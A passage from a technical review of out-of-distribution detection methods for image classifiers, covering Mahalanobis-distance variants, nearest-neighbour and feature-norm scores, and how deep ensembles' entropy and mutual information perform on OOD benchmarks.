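Here MD_c is the squared distance to class c and MD_0 is the squared distance to the single Gaussian. Directions in which all the classes have the same mean contribute equally to both distances, so their contributions cancel. In the two-feature example, the single Gaussian has mean (3, 0) and a variance of 13 in the first direction (4 within the classes plus 9 between them) and still 0.25 in the second.

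| Feature vector | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the mean of class A | 0 | −0.69 |
| (2, 0) | 1 | 0.92 |
| (3, 0), halfway between the classes | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| (0, 2) | 16 | −0.69 |

The relative distance ranks the point halfway between the classes as the most unfamiliar. This suits near-OOD detection, because a new class may combine features of known ones. But (0, 2) now has the same score as the mean of class A, although no training image is likely to have such features. The relative distance therefore discards some evidence that could help detect a far input.

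On the CIFAR-100 network, the relative distance raised the AUROC from 75.0% to 81.1%. It was also less sensitive to the length of training. As a network for genomic sequences became more accurate, the AUROC of the plain distance fell from 66% to 53%, while the AUROC of the relative distance rose and then levelled off.

The relative distance isn't always better. With a large vision transformer that Ren and colleagues fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, the plain distance reached 94.4% on CIFAR-10 and the relative one 93.1%. They suspect that fine-tuning had removed most of the uninformative directions. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) corrects the weighting in another way, by adjusting the covariance matrix. This raised the plain distance's average near-OOD AUROC from 68.8% to 79.8%, which also suggests that the weights of the directions cause much of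 the trouble.

### Normalising the length

The Mahalanobis distance has a separate weakness on some far inputs. If the features of a class followed a Gaussian in many dimensions, nearly all its images would have feature vectors of similar length. Müller and Hein (2025) found in *Mahalanobis++* that the lengths vary far more than that in many ImageNet networks, both within and between classes. In these networks, the distance tends to grow with the length of the feature vector h, whether or not the image is familiar.

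An experiment with a network called SwinV2-B showed how the length of an image's feature vector affects detection. Doubling the length for OOD images, while leaving the features of familiar images unchanged, let the detector catch every OOD image. Halving the length or replacing the features with zeros made it accept every OOD image as familiar.

Blank and single-colour images often produce weak activations, so their feature vectors are short. This explains why Mahalanobis detectors can miss the simple synthetic images of Bitterwolf and colleagues. Müller and Hein counted a test as failed if the detector accepted at least 10% of the synthetic images as familiar. The plain Mahalanobis distance failed 10 of 17 tests on SwinV2-B and 14 of 17 on another transformer.

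Their remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its length before any other step:

$$\hat{h} = \frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert_2}$$

For example, (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). The class means, the covariance and the distance of a new image all use the normalised vectors. With this change, both networks passed all 17 tests. Across 44 ImageNet networks, the average share of OOD images mistaken for familiar ones fell by 9.6 points on near sets and 6.1 points on far sets. The exceptions were mostly transformers whose training recipe already produced features of similar length, which supports Müller and Hein's explanation.

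### Nearest neighbours and distances to all classes

The k-nearest-neighbour (KNN) detector avoids the Gaussian assumption. It stores the normalised features of the training images and scores a new image by the distance from its own normalised features to the k-th closest stored vector:

$$S(x) = \lVert \hat{h} - \hat{h}_{(k)} \rVert_2$$

For vectors of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, so KNN compares directions. KNN can handle a class whose features form two separate clusters, such as front and side views of cars. The Mahalanobis distance is measured from the class mean, which would lie in the empty space between those clusters.

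KNN should detect an input whose features fall in an empty region, and far inputs are more likely to fall in one. If an input from a new class falls in a crowded region, its neighbours are close and its score is low. KNN also gives every feature equal weight, so many irrelevant features can outweigh a small but meaningful difference.

KNN needs only one network, but it takes time and memory. A ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features per image, so storing them for all 1.2 million ImageNet training images takes about ten gigabytes. The Mahalanobis distance needs only about 25 megabytes for its class means and covariance matrix. SHE, a method similar to KNN that takes less time and memory, keeps one template per class and measures the distance to that template.

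Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, use the distances to all the classes instead of only the nearest. They found that a familiar image is usually close to one class mean and far from all the others, so its distances have a high variance. OOD images tend to have a less distinct nearest class and a lower variance. MahaVar therefore subtracts a multiple of the variance from the Mahalanobis++ score:

$$S(x) = \min_c d_c - \alpha \, \mathrm{Var}_c(d_c)$$

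Here d_c is the squared distance to class c after normalisation, and α is a constant the user chooses. Kim and Yoon attribute the pattern to neural collapse, the tendency of long training to pull each class tightly around its mean and to space the means equally. A perfectly even arrangement of 1,000 classes needs at least 999 dimensions, but ViT-B, a common vision transformer, has only 768 features. The variance separates familiar from OOD images less well in networks with too few features for this arrangement.

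The variance should help most for an input between several classes. A new class very close to one known class has nearly the same pattern of distances as that class, so the variance doesn't help there.

### MDSEns is not a deep ensemble

OpenOOD lists the plain Mahalanobis detector as MDS and another version as MDSEns. The "Ens" stands for a feature ensemble that Lee and colleagues included in their original method. They computed a Mahalanobis score M_ℓ at several layers ℓ of one network and added them with weights α_ℓ:

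$$M(x) = \sum_{\ell} \alpha_\ell \, M_\ell(x)$$

Early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges and colours, so they can reveal differences in image style that the last layer's features have lost. MDSEns uses one network from one training run, and doesn't average class probabilities or measure disagreement between networks. Its results, including an AUROC below 50% on near-OOD inputs for CIFAR-100, are therefore not evidence about deep ensembles.

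The method also differs in its weights. *Igeood* (2022) describes it as fitting them by logistic regression on a mixture of ID and OOD validation images. This exposes the method to the dataset-recognition problem that Lee and Kang measured.

### The length of the feature vector

Mahalanobis++ discards the length of h, but other detectors use it as the score. The simplest is S(x) = −‖h‖₂, which treats short vectors as unfamiliar. The reason lies in how a classifier learns. Apart from the constant b_k, each logit is a product of lengths and an angle:

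$$w_k \cdot h = \lVert w_k \rVert \, \lVert h \rVert \cos\theta_k$$

Once the correct class has the largest logit, a longer h increases the gap between that logit and the others, which reduces the training loss. For example, if the constants are zero, doubling h turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into 4, 2 and 0, and the top probability rises from 0.67 to 0.87. Training therefore tends to lengthen the feature vectors of training images. According to *Out-of-distribution detection based on subspace projection of high-dimensional features* (2024), unfamiliar images activate the network less because they lack some of the patterns that the features respond to.

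This tendency has exceptions. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) uses the length of the activations to detect OOD inputs, but points out that unrecognisable images can also activate a network's filters strongly. The method makes artificial OOD images from the training images and measures the part of the network where activation lengths differ most between the two sets.

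Müller and Hein found that, in the ImageNet networks they examined, natural images of new classes from the NINCO dataset often had longer feature vectors than ImageNet's own test images, while noise and other synthetic images had shorter ones. They attribute the earlier evidence that out-of-distribution inputs have shorter vectors largely to simple networks trained for a very long time.

The exception probably arises because new classes share parts with known ones. A photograph of an unfamiliar animal can contain clear fur, eyes and legs, which activate features that the network learned from other animals. The length of the feature vector should therefore be a poor guide to near inputs, but a better one to blank or noisy images. The plain Mahalanobis distance can fail on those images because a short vector can score as familiar.

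The length of a feature vector can also mislead a detector on familiar images. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) gives the example of a perfect picture of a cat whose feature vector is unusually long. A detector that models how common each feature vector is could flag the picture because its vector is rare. In the paper's experiments, normalising the features greatly improved detection on far datasets such as house numbers.

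GradNorm combines length with the class probabilities. It measures how far the probabilities are from uniform, computes the gradient of that measure with respect to the last layer's weights, and adds up the absolute values. For the usual measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution, the sum has a simple form:

$$\lVert h \rVert_1 \times \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left| p_k - \tfrac{1}{K} \right|$$

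GradNorm scores an input by multiplying the sum of its absolute feature values by a second factor, which is large when one class takes most of the probability. A low score marks the input as OOD. Probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 give a second factor of about 0.66. Halving every feature value without changing these probabilities would halve the score. Both factors should be low for a blank image. GradNorm misses inputs from a new class that activate many features and closely resemble one known class, because both factors are high.

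### Clipping, pruning and the residual

ReAct and ASH change the feature vector before the last layer computes the logits, and then usually apply the energy score. Kim and Yoon describe ReAct as a response to the extreme activations that OOD images tend to produce. It replaces every feature value above a limit c with c:

$$\bar{h}_j = \min(h_j, c)$$

Suppose an OOD image has features (1, 1, 1, 6) and a familiar one has (3, 2, 2, 2). If a class gives every feature a weight of 1, both images have a logit of 9. Capping each feature at 3 lowers the OOD image's logit to 6 and leaves the familiar image's at 9. The cap should help when a few very strong activations create a false match, as a repetitive texture might. It can't help with a near-OOD input that activates a known class's features at normal strength.

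ASH prunes each image's activations by setting the smallest ones, often the majority, to zero. It then rescales the rest by a factor that it computes from the image's own activations. This is meant to remove weak activations that carry little information about the class and to increase the difference between the logits of familiar and OOD images. Kim and Yoon cite later work in which rescaling without pruning did about as well, so the pruning may not be essential.

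Zhang and colleagues found that these methods were the two best post-hoc detectors on a ResNet-50 but did much worse on transformers. A ResNet's penultimate features can't be negative, so a large value means that a pattern is present and zero means that it is absent. Transformer features can have either sign, so it is less clear what clipping or pruning them does.

ViM adds information that the logits lack. It first finds the main directions in which the training features vary, and then splits a new feature vector into the part along those directions and the rest, which is the residual r. If the main direction in a two-feature network runs along the first axis, the residual of (3, 1) is (0, 1), with length 1. ViM turns the length of the residual into the logit of an extra "unknown" class, and the OOD score is that class's softmax probability:

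$$S(x) = \frac{e^{\alpha \lVert r \rVert}}{e^{\alpha \lVert r \rVert} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}}$$

ViM uses training images to compute a constant α that brings the residual to the same scale as the logits. The logarithm of S/(1 − S) equals α‖r‖ + E(x), where E(x) is the energy at T = 1. ViM therefore ranks images by their energy plus a penalty for features outside the main training directions.

A far image may contain patterns that the training images lack, which gives it a large residual even if its logits look ordinary. An image of a new class built from familiar parts lies mostly within the main directions, so its residual is small and ViM adds little to the energy score. The relative Mahalanobis distance removes much of the evidence from directions that the classes share, while ViM adds evidence from directions in which the training images vary little. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, ViM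 did better on the far sets (92.7% against 86.4%) and the relative distance did better on the near ones (77.0% against 72.1%).

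## What an ensemble's entropy and disagreement measure

A deep ensemble can be uncertain because every member is unsure or, unlike a single network, because confident members disagree. Many researchers expected this disagreement to reveal unfamiliar inputs. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues, 2026) still describes members as agreeing near the training samples and diverging far from them.

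### Splitting the entropy into two parts

Let p_mk be the probability that member m gives to class k, and let p̄_k be the average of these probabilities over the M members. The ensemble entropy is the entropy of the averaged probabilities. Writing one p̄_k as an average over members gives

$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_k \bar p_k \log \bar p_k = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sum_k p_{mk} \log \bar p_k$$

The average entropy is the mean of the members' own entropies:

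$$\bar H = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sum_k p_{mk} \log p_{mk}$$

Subtracting the average entropy from the ensemble entropy leaves the mutual information (MI):

$$\mathrm{MI} = H(\bar p) - \bar H = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sum_k p_{mk} \log \frac{p_{mk}}{\bar p_k}$$

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between member m's probabilities and the average. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. MI is therefore the members' mean KL divergence from their average, and

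$$\text{ensemble entropy} = \text{average entropy} + \text{MI}$$

Three examples with two members and three classes show how the parts behave. The values are in nats, the unit that natural logarithms give.

| Members | Probabilities | Ensemble entropy | Average entropy | MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both undecided | (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Confident and opposed | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.63 |
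| Confident and agreed | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0 |

Ensemble entropy is nearly the same for the undecided members and the opposed ones, as is one minus the top averaged probability (0.50 and 0.505). MI clearly separates the two cases. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) uses all three scores and notes that MI is high when the members are confident but inconsistent. If both members confidently make the same mistake on an unfamiliar input, all three scores are low and the ensemble fails to detect it.

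If we pick a member at random and draw a class from its probabilities, mutual information (MI) is the amount by which knowing the member reduces the uncertainty about the class. MI can't exceed the uncertainty about which member was picked, so for M members it is at most log M, or 0.69 nats for two members and 1.61 for five.

Gillis and Trappenberg trace the decomposition to information theory from the 1960s and describe it as standard in OOD detection. In their terms, average entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the data, as when a photograph is too blurred to identify. MI measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the limits of what the networks have learned. *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (2018) similarly treats entropy as total uncertainty and MI as the spread of the ensemble.

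This gives MI an apparent advantage as a detection score. A familiar but ambiguous image, such as a blurred animal that could be a cat or a dog, should leave every member undecided in the same way. The image then has high ensemble entropy, which risks a false alarm, but low MI. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) calls this mixing of the two kinds of uncertainty a potential pitfall of entropy. It adds that entropy can still separate familiar from unfamiliar images better than MI on curated datasets, which contain few ambiguous images.

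### Variance, votes and other measures of disagreement

MI isn't the only way to measure disagreement. One alternative is the variance of the members' probabilities, calculated class by class. The variance has its own decomposition, which *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) uses in place of the entropy version:

$$\bar p_k(1-\bar p_k) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_{mk}(1-p_{mk}) + \mathrm{Var}_m(p_{mk})$$

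For the first class in the confident and opposed example, this is 0.250 = 0.015 + 0.235. Adding the variances of all three classes gives a disagreement score of 0.47. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) derives both this sum and MI from the same general formula, measuring prediction errors with the squared error for the sum and the logarithmic loss for MI.

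A simpler measure is the share of members whose top class differs from the ensemble's. Hofman and colleagues derive a graded version, which measures how much more probability each member gives to its own top class than to the ensemble's. Both measures are zero when all members have the same top class, even if their confidence differs. For example, if one member gives cat a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.6, with the rest on dog, both measures are zero but MI is 0.06 nats.

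*Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) proposes comparing the members with each other instead of with their average. Its measure, the expected KL divergence between pairs of members, is never smaller than MI. Unlike MI, it has no maximum, so one member that gives almost no probability to another's most probable class can dominate the score.

MI may not measure ignorance at all. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) finds several incoherencies in using it that way. One common objection is that MI isn't highest under complete ignorance. If a very large ensemble's predictions are spread evenly over every possible set of three class probabilities, its MI is only 0.27 nats. If instead a third of the members were certain of each class, the averaged probabilities would be the same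 but MI would be 1.10 nats. MI is higher in the second case because the members confidently disagree, and members that know nothing about an input need not do that.

*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* also lists the objection that MI doesn't reliably grow when predictions spread out around an unchanged average. This objection seems mistaken, since Hofman and colleagues prove that MI never falls in that situation.

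### A test on nine datasets

Xia and Bouganis tested whether disagreement reveals OOD inputs. They trained five ResNet-50 networks from different random seeds on ImageNet-200, here an earlier 200-class subset of ImageNet. On average, a single network misclassified 19.0% of ordinary test images, while the ensemble misclassified 16.3%.

The nine OOD datasets varied widely. Near-ImageNet-200 contains other ImageNet classes that resemble the training classes. Caltech-45 contains 45 object categories from another collection. OpenImage-O, iNaturalist and Textures are the far-OOD sets in OpenOOD v1.5. One medical set contains frames from colonoscopy videos, and another contains microscope images of colorectal cancer tissue. The noise set contains 10,000 images of random pixels with varying contrast and resolution. ImageNet-O contains images that a trained ResNet classified with high confidence.

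They compared single-network scores, averaged over the five networks, with scores from the whole ensemble. "Averaged energy" in the table is the mean of the five networks' energy scores.

| AUROC (%), Xia and Bouganis | One network: entropy | One network: energy | Ensemble entropy | Average entropy | MI | Averaged energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-ImageNet-200 | 78.18 | 75.96 | 79.70 | 79.75 | 77.94 | 77.60 |
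| Caltech-45 | 86.13 | 88.23 | 88.15 | 88.22 | 83.75 | 89.99 |
| OpenImage-O | 86.21 | 86.43 | 88.14 | 88.29 | 83.46 | 88.30 |
| iNaturalist | 89.64 | 90.78 | 91.05 | 91.67 | 81.97 | 92.43 |
| Textures | 88.69 | 92.93 | 91.86 | 91.23 | 88.43 | 94.55 |
| Colonoscopy | 92.94 | 95.40 | 95.22 | 95.26 | 89.11 | 96.87 |
| Colorectal tissue | 91.95 | 98.25 | 93.63 | 93.97 | 82.14 | 99.08 |
| Noise | 83.61 | 91.99 | 86.95 | 85.67 | 84.92 | 94.00 |
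| ImageNet-O | 76.51 | 77.10 | 79.17 | 78.56 | 79.41 | 78.64 |
| Mean of nine | 85.98 | 88.56 | 88.21 | 88.07 | 83.46 | 90.16 |

MI had the lowest mean AUROC of the six scores, below even the entropy of one network. It trailed single-network entropy by 0.2 points on Near-ImageNet-200, 7.7 on iNaturalist and 9.8 on colorectal tissue. If disagreement grew reliably with distance from the training data, MI should have compared better with single-network entropy on the last two datasets than on the first. However, MI nearly matched single-network entropy on textures and slightly beat it on noise.

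The problem is larger when measured by FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. On iNaturalist, FPR95 was 90% for MI and 59% for single-network entropy. A user who chose MI because it seemed the purest measure of epistemic uncertainty would have used five times the compute for a worse detector than a single network's entropy.

The AUROC of ensemble entropy was much lower on Near-ImageNet-200 (79.70%) than on textures (91.86%) or colonoscopy frames (95.22%). Yet it was 3.7 points higher than the AUROC of a single network's energy on Near-ImageNet-200, while it was 1.1 points lower on textures and 4.6 points lower on colorectal tissue.

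Most of that change in rank comes from the choice of score. Replacing one network's entropy with the average entropy of five networks raised AUROC by 1.6 points on Near-ImageNet-200 and by 2.0 to 2.5 points on every other set. Replacing entropy with energy in a single network lowered AUROC by 2.2 points on Near-ImageNet-200 but raised it by 4.2 on textures and 8.4 on noise. An ensemble that averages energy shows the same pattern. It had the best mean, but on Near-ImageNet-200 it scored slightly below the entropy of one network.

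Small differences in the table deserve little weight because Xia and Bouganis trained only one ensemble of one network design. The single networks varied most on noise, where two standard deviations of the energy's AUROC was 7.6 points, so the ensemble's five-point deficit there could be partly chance. On Near-ImageNet-200, two standard deviations was 1.2 points, well below the ensemble's lead.

### Why disagreement was a poor signal

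Xia and Bouganis explain the result with the decomposition. The members' predictions were usually much less confident on OOD images than on familiar ones, so average entropy was high. (The paper describes it as lower at one point, evidently by mistake, since lower entropy would have produced AUROCs below 50%.) High MI requires members to predict different classes confidently. When every member spreads its probability over many classes, their predictions overlap and MI stays small.

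With K classes, ensemble entropy can't exceed log K, so

$$\mathrm{MI} \le \log K - \bar H$$

With three classes, the maximum entropy is 1.10 nats, so if the members' average entropy is 0.69, MI can be at most 0.41. When every member assigns equal probability to all three classes, MI must be zero, its lowest possible value, because the average entropy is already 1.10.

With 200 classes, this limit leaves more room for members to disagree even when their average entropy is high. If one member spread its probability evenly over 50 classes and another over a different 50, their average entropy would be 3.91 nats and their MI would be 0.69, the maximum for two members. But members trained on the same images probably spread their probability over similar classes for a given input, which would explain the low MI that Xia and Bouganis observed at high average entropy.

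They also compared familiar and OOD images with the same average entropy. If disagreement added useful evidence, the OOD images should have had higher MI. They found little difference, except that MI was slightly higher for textures. The AUROCs are consistent with this. Ensemble entropy, which adds MI to average entropy, had a higher AUROC than average entropy alone on textures but a lower one on iNaturalist and OpenImage-O.

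MI also varied much less than average entropy, so average entropy largely determined the ensemble entropy. Their maximum values make this likely, since MI in an ensemble of five can't exceed 1.61 nats, while the entropy of a prediction over 200 classes can reach 5.30 nats.

ImageNet-O was the main exception. MI had the highest AUROC there, but only by 0.2 points over ensemble entropy, and averaged energy had a slightly better FPR95. Xia and Bouganis suggest that the new ResNets were also confident on many of these deliberately chosen images, which made average entropy a weaker signal and allowed confident members to disagree more. They cite a similar effect in machine translation, where disagreement helps detect when models confidently copy an unfamiliar input instead of translating it.

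An ensemble's entropy is the sum of its MI and its members' average entropy. If two inputs have the same ensemble entropy, the one with higher MI must therefore have lower average entropy, so at least one member is more confident on it than on the other. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* proves a result of this kind and uses it to explain why a single network's softmax entropy can't reliably measure epistemic uncertainty. MI is most useful when individual networks are confidently wrong in different ways, since networks that are simply unsure already have high entropy.

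### Later tests of mutual information

Hofman and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about MI. They trained ensembles of five ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and compared three measures of disagreement. Each value is an average of three runs.

| AUROC (%), Hofman and colleagues | MI | Summed variance | Vote measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (near) | 86.0 | 85.2 | 76.2 |
| Places365 (far) | 85.6 | 84.6 | 75.8 |
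| SVHN, house numbers (far) | 87.2 | 86.8 | 77.6 |

They conclude that MI performs best for OOD detection. The comparison supports this only among measures of disagreement, because it doesn't include ensemble entropy, average entropy or energy, so it is compatible with Xia and Bouganis's result. The vote measure did much worse, probably because it ignores how confident the members are. MI also detected the near set about as well as the two far ones, so these results show little sign that disagreement grows with distance.

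Hofman and colleagues add that the result depends on the kind of shift in the benchmark, and they found that other measures work better for other tasks. Their vote measure worked best for choosing which unlabelled images a person should label next.

MI beat the ensemble's confidence in a test on medical data. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) tested a five-member ensemble on MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records, with intensive-care patients as the familiar group and newborns as the OOD group. The AUROC was 75.2% for MI, 75.0% for the variance and 70.1% for maximum softmax probability (MSP). The test used 44 numerical features per patient instead of images, and only one trained ensemble. It did not include ensemble entropy, so it shows that MI beat MSP but not whether it would beat entropy.

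The paper's own score, which divides each class's variance by that class's average probability, reached 75.3%. Its near tie with MI is unsurprising, because half the sum of these ratios approximates MI when disagreements are small. Average scores can mislead, as the plain variance shows. Its mean was 2.72 times as high for newborns as for intensive-care patients, compared with 2.32 times for MI, but it separated the two groups slightly less well because its values varied more within each group.

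*A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) tests Bregman information, a general measure of spread that includes MI as a special case. With strict thresholds, it remained more reliable than confidence scores as image corruption increased. The test images showed known classes, so the result applies to covariate shift, not to detecting new classes.

MI may also vary with ambiguity in practice. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) compared epistemic estimates from several methods on ImageNet with a reference measure of each image's ambiguity and found positive rank correlations of up to 0.45. An estimate that captured only missing knowledge might be expected to show a much lower correlation. The paper points out that both parts of the entropy decomposition come from the same logits, which limits how differently they can behave. Taking epistemic uncertainty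 from the Mahalanobis distance and aleatoric uncertainty from an ordinary softmax classifier gave less correlated estimates that still performed reasonably well.

### Members as separate detectors

If disagreement is a poor score, something else must explain why the ensemble outperformed its members. Xia and Bouganis propose that each member is itself a detector and that the members make different mistakes. One network may be too confident about a picture of an unfamiliar bird, and another about a picture of an unfamiliar plant. Averaging their scores lets each compensate for the other's error.

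In this explanation, averaging requires only that the members make detection errors on different inputs, whereas MI uses their disagreement about an input's class as evidence that the input is OOD. Average entropy beat single-network entropy on all nine sets without directly measuring disagreement, which supports this explanation.

Xia and Bouganis give a mathematical argument for averaging. They convert each member's score U into a probability q_m that the input is OOD, using the same linear function aU + b for every member, so that averaging the scores is the same as averaging the probabilities. For an input that really is OOD, Jensen's inequality then gives

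$$-\log\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m q_m\right) \le \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \left(-\log q_m\right)$$

The left side is the logarithmic loss of the combined detector, and the right side is the average loss of its members. For example, if two members give an OOD input probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, their average of 0.6 has a loss of 0.51, while the members' mean loss is 0.65. The same inequality holds for familiar inputs with 1 − q_m in place of q_m.

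The argument guarantees less than the experiment shows. It compares the ensemble with its average member, so the best member may still do better. It also concerns the logarithmic loss, whereas AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose three members score one OOD image and one familiar image:

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOD image | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
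| Familiar image | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.53 |

Two of the three members order the images correctly, so the members' mean AUROC is 67%. The averaged scores put the images in the wrong order, so their AUROC is 0%. By Jensen's inequality, the average still has a lower logarithmic loss on both images than the members do on average. Averaging improves AUROC only when large errors like the third member's are rare enough or cancel out, which has to be checked by experiment.

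If an ensemble's members are detectors, one can average any detection score across them, including scores that work better than entropy. Averaged energy had the highest mean AUROC in the nine-dataset test, and it beat single-network energy on every dataset. Xia and Bouganis expect averaging to improve other strong scores too.

### How much training runs differ, and what to average

In *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023) trained five DenseNet-121 networks on ImageNet-1K with different random seeds to measure how much detection varies between training runs. The networks' accuracies on ordinary images ranged only from 74.25% to 74.46%, but their ability to detect out-of-distribution inputs varied much more.

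RankFeat, a detector that removes the strongest component of an image's feature matrix before computing the logits, had the widest spread. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the share of iNaturalist images it passed as familiar ranged from 46.6% to 84.7% depending on the network. The best detector also depended on the run. Energy let through 53.3% of these images with the network where RankFeat let through 84.7%, and 60.9% with the network where RankFeat let through 46.6%. A benchmark that tests only one network could rank either detector first.

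Fang and colleagues average the members' outputs before applying a detector. They average the logits for MSP and energy, and the feature vectors for the Mahalanobis distance. Averaging the members' scores instead can give a different result. Suppose two members produce the logits (5, 0, 0) and (0, 5, 0). Each has an energy of −5.01, so the average of their energies is also −5.01. Averaging the logits first gives (2.5, 2.5, 0), which has an energy of −3.23, indicating a less familiar input. The energy of the averaged logits is never lower than the average of the energies, and it is higher when the members disagree about the differences between logits. Averaging logits therefore brings some disagreement back into the score.

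Averaging features makes sense less obviously, because nothing in separate training makes networks use the same position in the feature vector for the same pattern. The tenth feature might respond to fur in one network and to wheels in another. Fang and colleagues raise a similar concern about networks of different designs. The averaged vector is still a fixed function of the image, so one can compute class means and a covariance matrix from the averaged training features. Averaging loses information that joining the vectors end to end would keep, but it doesn't make the distance meaningless.

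Their results show gains for both approaches. The values for four members are averages over three random selections from the five networks.

| AUROC (%), Fang and colleagues | iNaturalist, one network | iNaturalist, four | Textures, one network | Textures, four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 87.0 | 88.9 | 80.6 | 82.1 |
| Energy | 89.1 | 91.6 | 86.8 | 89.8 |
| GradNorm | 78.4 | 82.3 | 77.7 | 81.5 |
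| Mahalanobis | 62.4 | 72.4 | 67.2 | 81.8 |
| RankFeat | 84.2 | 91.8 | 91.9 | 96.4 |

Fang and colleagues attribute the large gains of the Mahalanobis distance and RankFeat to the richer information in features. The Mahalanobis distance also started low, so it had more room to improve. Most of the benefit came from the first networks added to the ensemble. For the energy score on iNaturalist, the second network added 1.8 points of AUROC, the third 0.7 and the fourth 0.1.

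The results also became more stable as members were added, but the experiment exaggerates this effect. Any two different groups of four from the same five networks share three members, so their results would be similar even if separately trained ensembles of four varied more.

Fang and colleagues tested whether independent training matters by slightly altering the weights of one trained network to make additional members. Ensembles of these altered copies improved detection less than ensembles of separately trained networks.

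They also compared ensembles with single networks of similar total size, such as three DenseNet-121 networks (about 24 million parameters in total) with one ResNet-50 (about 26 million). With energy as the score, the ensemble had the higher AUROC on all four OOD sets, including 89.5% against 86.0% on textures. With GradNorm, the ResNet-50 did better on three of the four. On CIFAR-10, three ResNet-18 networks scored well below a single wide network on house numbers (88.0% against 95.8% with energy) but matched or slightly beat it on three other sets. The ensembles and single networks have roughly equal parameter counts but different designs, so neither size nor ensembling alone explains the differences.

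The main alternative to averaging the members' outputs is to compute a detection score for each member and then combine the scores. Fang and colleagues compared their averaging method with ZODE, which converts each member's score into a p-value (a measure of how unusual the score would be for a familiar input) and then combines the p-values. With four DenseNet-121 networks and energy as the score, averaging logits gave a mean AUROC of 89.0% and ZODE 88.7%. With MSP, ZODE was ahead by 84.7% to 83.8%. Averaging had a clearer advantage in the share of OOD images that passed as familiar, which with energy was 50.6%, against 56.8% for ZODE. Fang and colleagues didn't test the simple averaging of energies that Xia and Bouganis used.

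Fang and colleagues also prove that the gap between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data is smaller for an ensemble of linear classifiers than for its average member. The shifted data in their model keep the same two labels, so the proof concerns covariate shift and doesn't cover detecting new classes.

The OOD sets in these experiments, for both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, contain textures, scenes, house numbers or plants, and none is a near-OOD set of the kind OpenOOD uses. The experiments show that averaging several training runs helps many detectors on mostly far inputs, but they don't establish whether the same gains appear on new classes close to the training classes.

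## How ensembles rank on near and far test sets

The OpenOOD benchmarks contain both near and far test sets. For each group, their results show an ensemble's AUROC and how it ranks against other detectors.

### The first OpenOOD results

Yang and colleagues ran one deep ensemble and 14 post-hoc detectors on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. These are the ensemble's scores beside six of the others:

| AUROC (%) | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far |
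|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 90.6 | 93.2 | 82.7 | 80.7 |
| MSP | 86.9 | 89.6 | 80.1 | 77.6 |
| Temperature scaling | 87.9 | 91.0 | 80.5 | 81.4 |
| Maximum logit | 86.1 | 88.8 | 81.0 | 78.6 |
| KNN | 90.5 | 92.8 | 79.9 | 82.2 |
| ViM | 88.0 | 92.7 | 74.9 | 82.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 66.5 | 88.8 | 51.4 | 70.1 |

The ensemble scored 2.6 points lower on near sets than on far ones for CIFAR-10, but 2.0 points higher on near sets for CIFAR-100. A single network's maximum softmax probability (MSP) shows the same pattern, with differences of 2.7 and 2.5 points. The scores therefore depend mostly on the test sets, and the ensemble has no particular weakness on near ones.

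The ensemble's rank contradicts the common claim more directly. It beat all 14 post-hoc detectors on both CIFAR-10 groups and on the near group for CIFAR-100. It trailed only on the far group for CIFAR-100, where it came fourth behind ViM, KNN and temperature scaling.

The ensemble's gain over MSP was about the same on near and far sets. On CIFAR-10 it was 3.7 points on near sets and 3.6 on far sets, and on CIFAR-100 it was 2.6 and 3.1 points.

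Results for networks trained on MNIST digits are less favourable to the ensemble. On the near sets (letters and clothes) it scored 96.1%, behind the Mahalanobis distance at 98.0% and KNN at 96.5%. On the far sets it scored 99.4%, and the only post-hoc detector that did better was Gram, which checks correlations between a network's activations. The ensemble beat MSP by 4.6 points on the near sets and by 0.9 on the far sets, where MSP already scored 98.5% and had little room to improve.

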